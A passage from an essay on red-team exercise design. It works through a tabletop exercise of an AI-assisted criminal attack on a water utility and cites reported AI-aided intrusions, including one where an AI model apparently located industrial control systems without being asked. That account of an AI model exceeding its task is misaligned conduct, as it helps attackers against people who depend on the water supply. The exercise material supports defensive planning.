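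|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A single event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, and an attack with a 2 percent chance per year might not happen for decades. Organisers should therefore also ask about smaller, more frequent events, such as how many utilities will report losing control of equipment within a year. Public registers can help settle these questions. For example, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records an attack in Monterrey. Part of the entry's text is AI-generated, so a scorer should also read the original reports.

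Scoring forecasts takes little work but a lot of patience. The study of Canadian intelligence forecasts shows that it is feasible, but we don't know whether it would make Red players more accurate. Gerber suggests a quicker use for forecasts: having planners review an assumption whenever the forecasts start to move away from it.

### An attack on a water utility

Suppose a regional government wants to rehearse an AI-aided attack on a water utility that serves 600,000 people. In the designers' first script, a criminal gang with no stated motive tells an AI model to take over the treatment plant. By midnight the gang controls the plant, has silenced the alarms and has poisoned the water. By morning 20,000 people are ill, and fake videos claim that the bottled water is contaminated too.

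The designers then look for evidence, and the Monterrey case is the closest match. Dragos, an industrial-security company that helped investigate the attack, describes it in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI models to compromise 11 government organisations and the utility. Dragos was struck that the AI had found the utility's industrial control systems without being asked to look for them, though the attack's sophistication did not impress it. The attempt to log in to the control systems failed, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026).

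Attackers got further in the United States. In July 2026, hackers targeted more than 100 water systems exposed to the internet and disrupted some of them, according to *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to running equipment by hand. One Michigan township lost its remote monitoring, but its water and sewer services continued safely, according to *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (DysruptionHub, 2026).

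The July attacks are good evidence of what can happen to a utility, but weaker evidence of what a gang would do. According to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026), the suspects are groups linked to Iran. They may care much less about ransom than a gang would. The designers also shouldn't assume that gangs will keep failing where the attacker in Monterrey did. In August, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) described AI as accelerating attacks on utilities.

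With this evidence, the designers write a profile.

| | The gang | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Good at breaking into office networks, new to water equipment, helped by a commercial AI model | Monterrey for the use of AI; the rest is a guess |
| People and money | Up to ten people and $1 million | Upper limit of RAND's third category |
| Time | Three months | RAND's third category and the length of the Mexican campaign |
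| Tolerance of risk | Will threaten the water supply but wants to avoid deaths | Designers' judgement, without a source |
| Goal | Ransom | Drawn by chance, with 80 percent odds |

They also decide that the exercise should test whether the utility can keep supplying safe water while its staff run the plant by hand. A detective and a former extortion negotiator play Red. Their moves are less exciting than the first script, and their second move fails. All the percentages are invented.

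| Red's move | Chance of failure | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the office network with an AI model's help | 40% | Succeeds | Observed |
| Get from there into the control systems | 80% | Fails, but the umpires override it | Plausible |
| Disrupt the controls so that staff must run the plant by hand | 50% | Succeeds | Plausible |
| Demand a ransom and claim to be able to poison the water | 5% | The utility can't immediately rule it out | Plausible |

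The first label may be wrong, because nobody knows whether the attacker in Monterrey was a gang. The third move is no more than plausible for a gang, because the suspects in the American cases are linked to a state. Red's last move is a bluff, so the gang doesn't have to poison anyone, but officials still face a hard decision about what to tell the public.

By Red's own figures, the gang had only a 12 percent chance of getting into the control systems (0.6 × 0.2) and a 6 percent chance of forcing staff to run the plant by hand (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5). The umpires overrode the failure because otherwise the staff would have had nothing to practise.

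After the first script, the report might have announced that criminals with AI can poison a city's water. The new one could read:

> This exercise tested whether the utility can supply safe water while staff run the plant by hand, not how likely an attack is. Red got into the office network but failed to reach the control systems. The umpires overrode that failure so that staff could practise. Red estimated that the gang had a 6 percent chance of forcing manual operation, and five specialists who did not take part estimated 2 to 15 percent. The utility ran out of trained operators after 14 hours, and would do so whatever caused the disruption.

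The estimates are for a single attempt, so the government also needs to know roughly how many gangs will try each year before it can compare a defence's cost with its expected benefit. But it can start training more operators straight away, since they would also be useful after a storm or an equipment failure.

### Do these rules make Red predictable?

A Red team that must produce evidence for every move will tend to repeat old attacks. The Blue team may then learn to expect those attacks and be unprepared for new ones, as Americans were on September 11. This objection is serious, especially for AI, where the evidence may be a year old by the time an exercise takes place.

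The rules let Red try something new if it is honest about the odds, so a move with a 10 percent chance will work about one time in ten. Organisers can also measure how predictable Red has become by having Blue write down a guess before each of Red's moves. Frequent correct guesses wouldn't necessarily mean that Red was unrealistic, because real attackers are often predictable too. The bank tests keep finding basic weaknesses, and the thieves who robbed Binance relied mostly on familiar methods.

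Still, umpires will rarely accept a new move if it needs evidence that nobody has yet. The bank tests leave room for such moves. One of the three scenarios in a TIBER-EU test can be what the ECB calls a scenario-X, which may use methods that specialists expect in future but nobody has seen yet. The EU's rules likewise allow at most one scenario that isn't based on a known threat, and the threat in that scenario can be "potentially fictive". The limit keeps most of the test realistic, although there is no published evidence that one scenario is the right number.

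An exercise could similarly reserve its final round for unrestricted play. Red would no longer need evidence or dice rolls for its moves, and the umpires would block only physically impossible ones. In the water exercise, the gang could then poison the supply. Officials might discover that they have no way to warn people who don't follow the news, which would be worth knowing even if no gang ever tried to poison the water.

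People may remember this round best, so players should write down their conclusions from the main exercise before the round begins, and the outside specialists should never hear about it. The report should describe the round in a separate section headed, for example, "Unrestricted play: not a forecast", and leave its moves out of any count of what Red did. These precautions are also proposals, and people may well remember a vivid story without its label.

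Someone should then investigate the ideas that the round produced. Suppose Red assumed that a single supplier maintains the control systems of every water utility in the region. If the government checks and confirms this, Red can use the supplier in ordinary play next time and cite the evidence.
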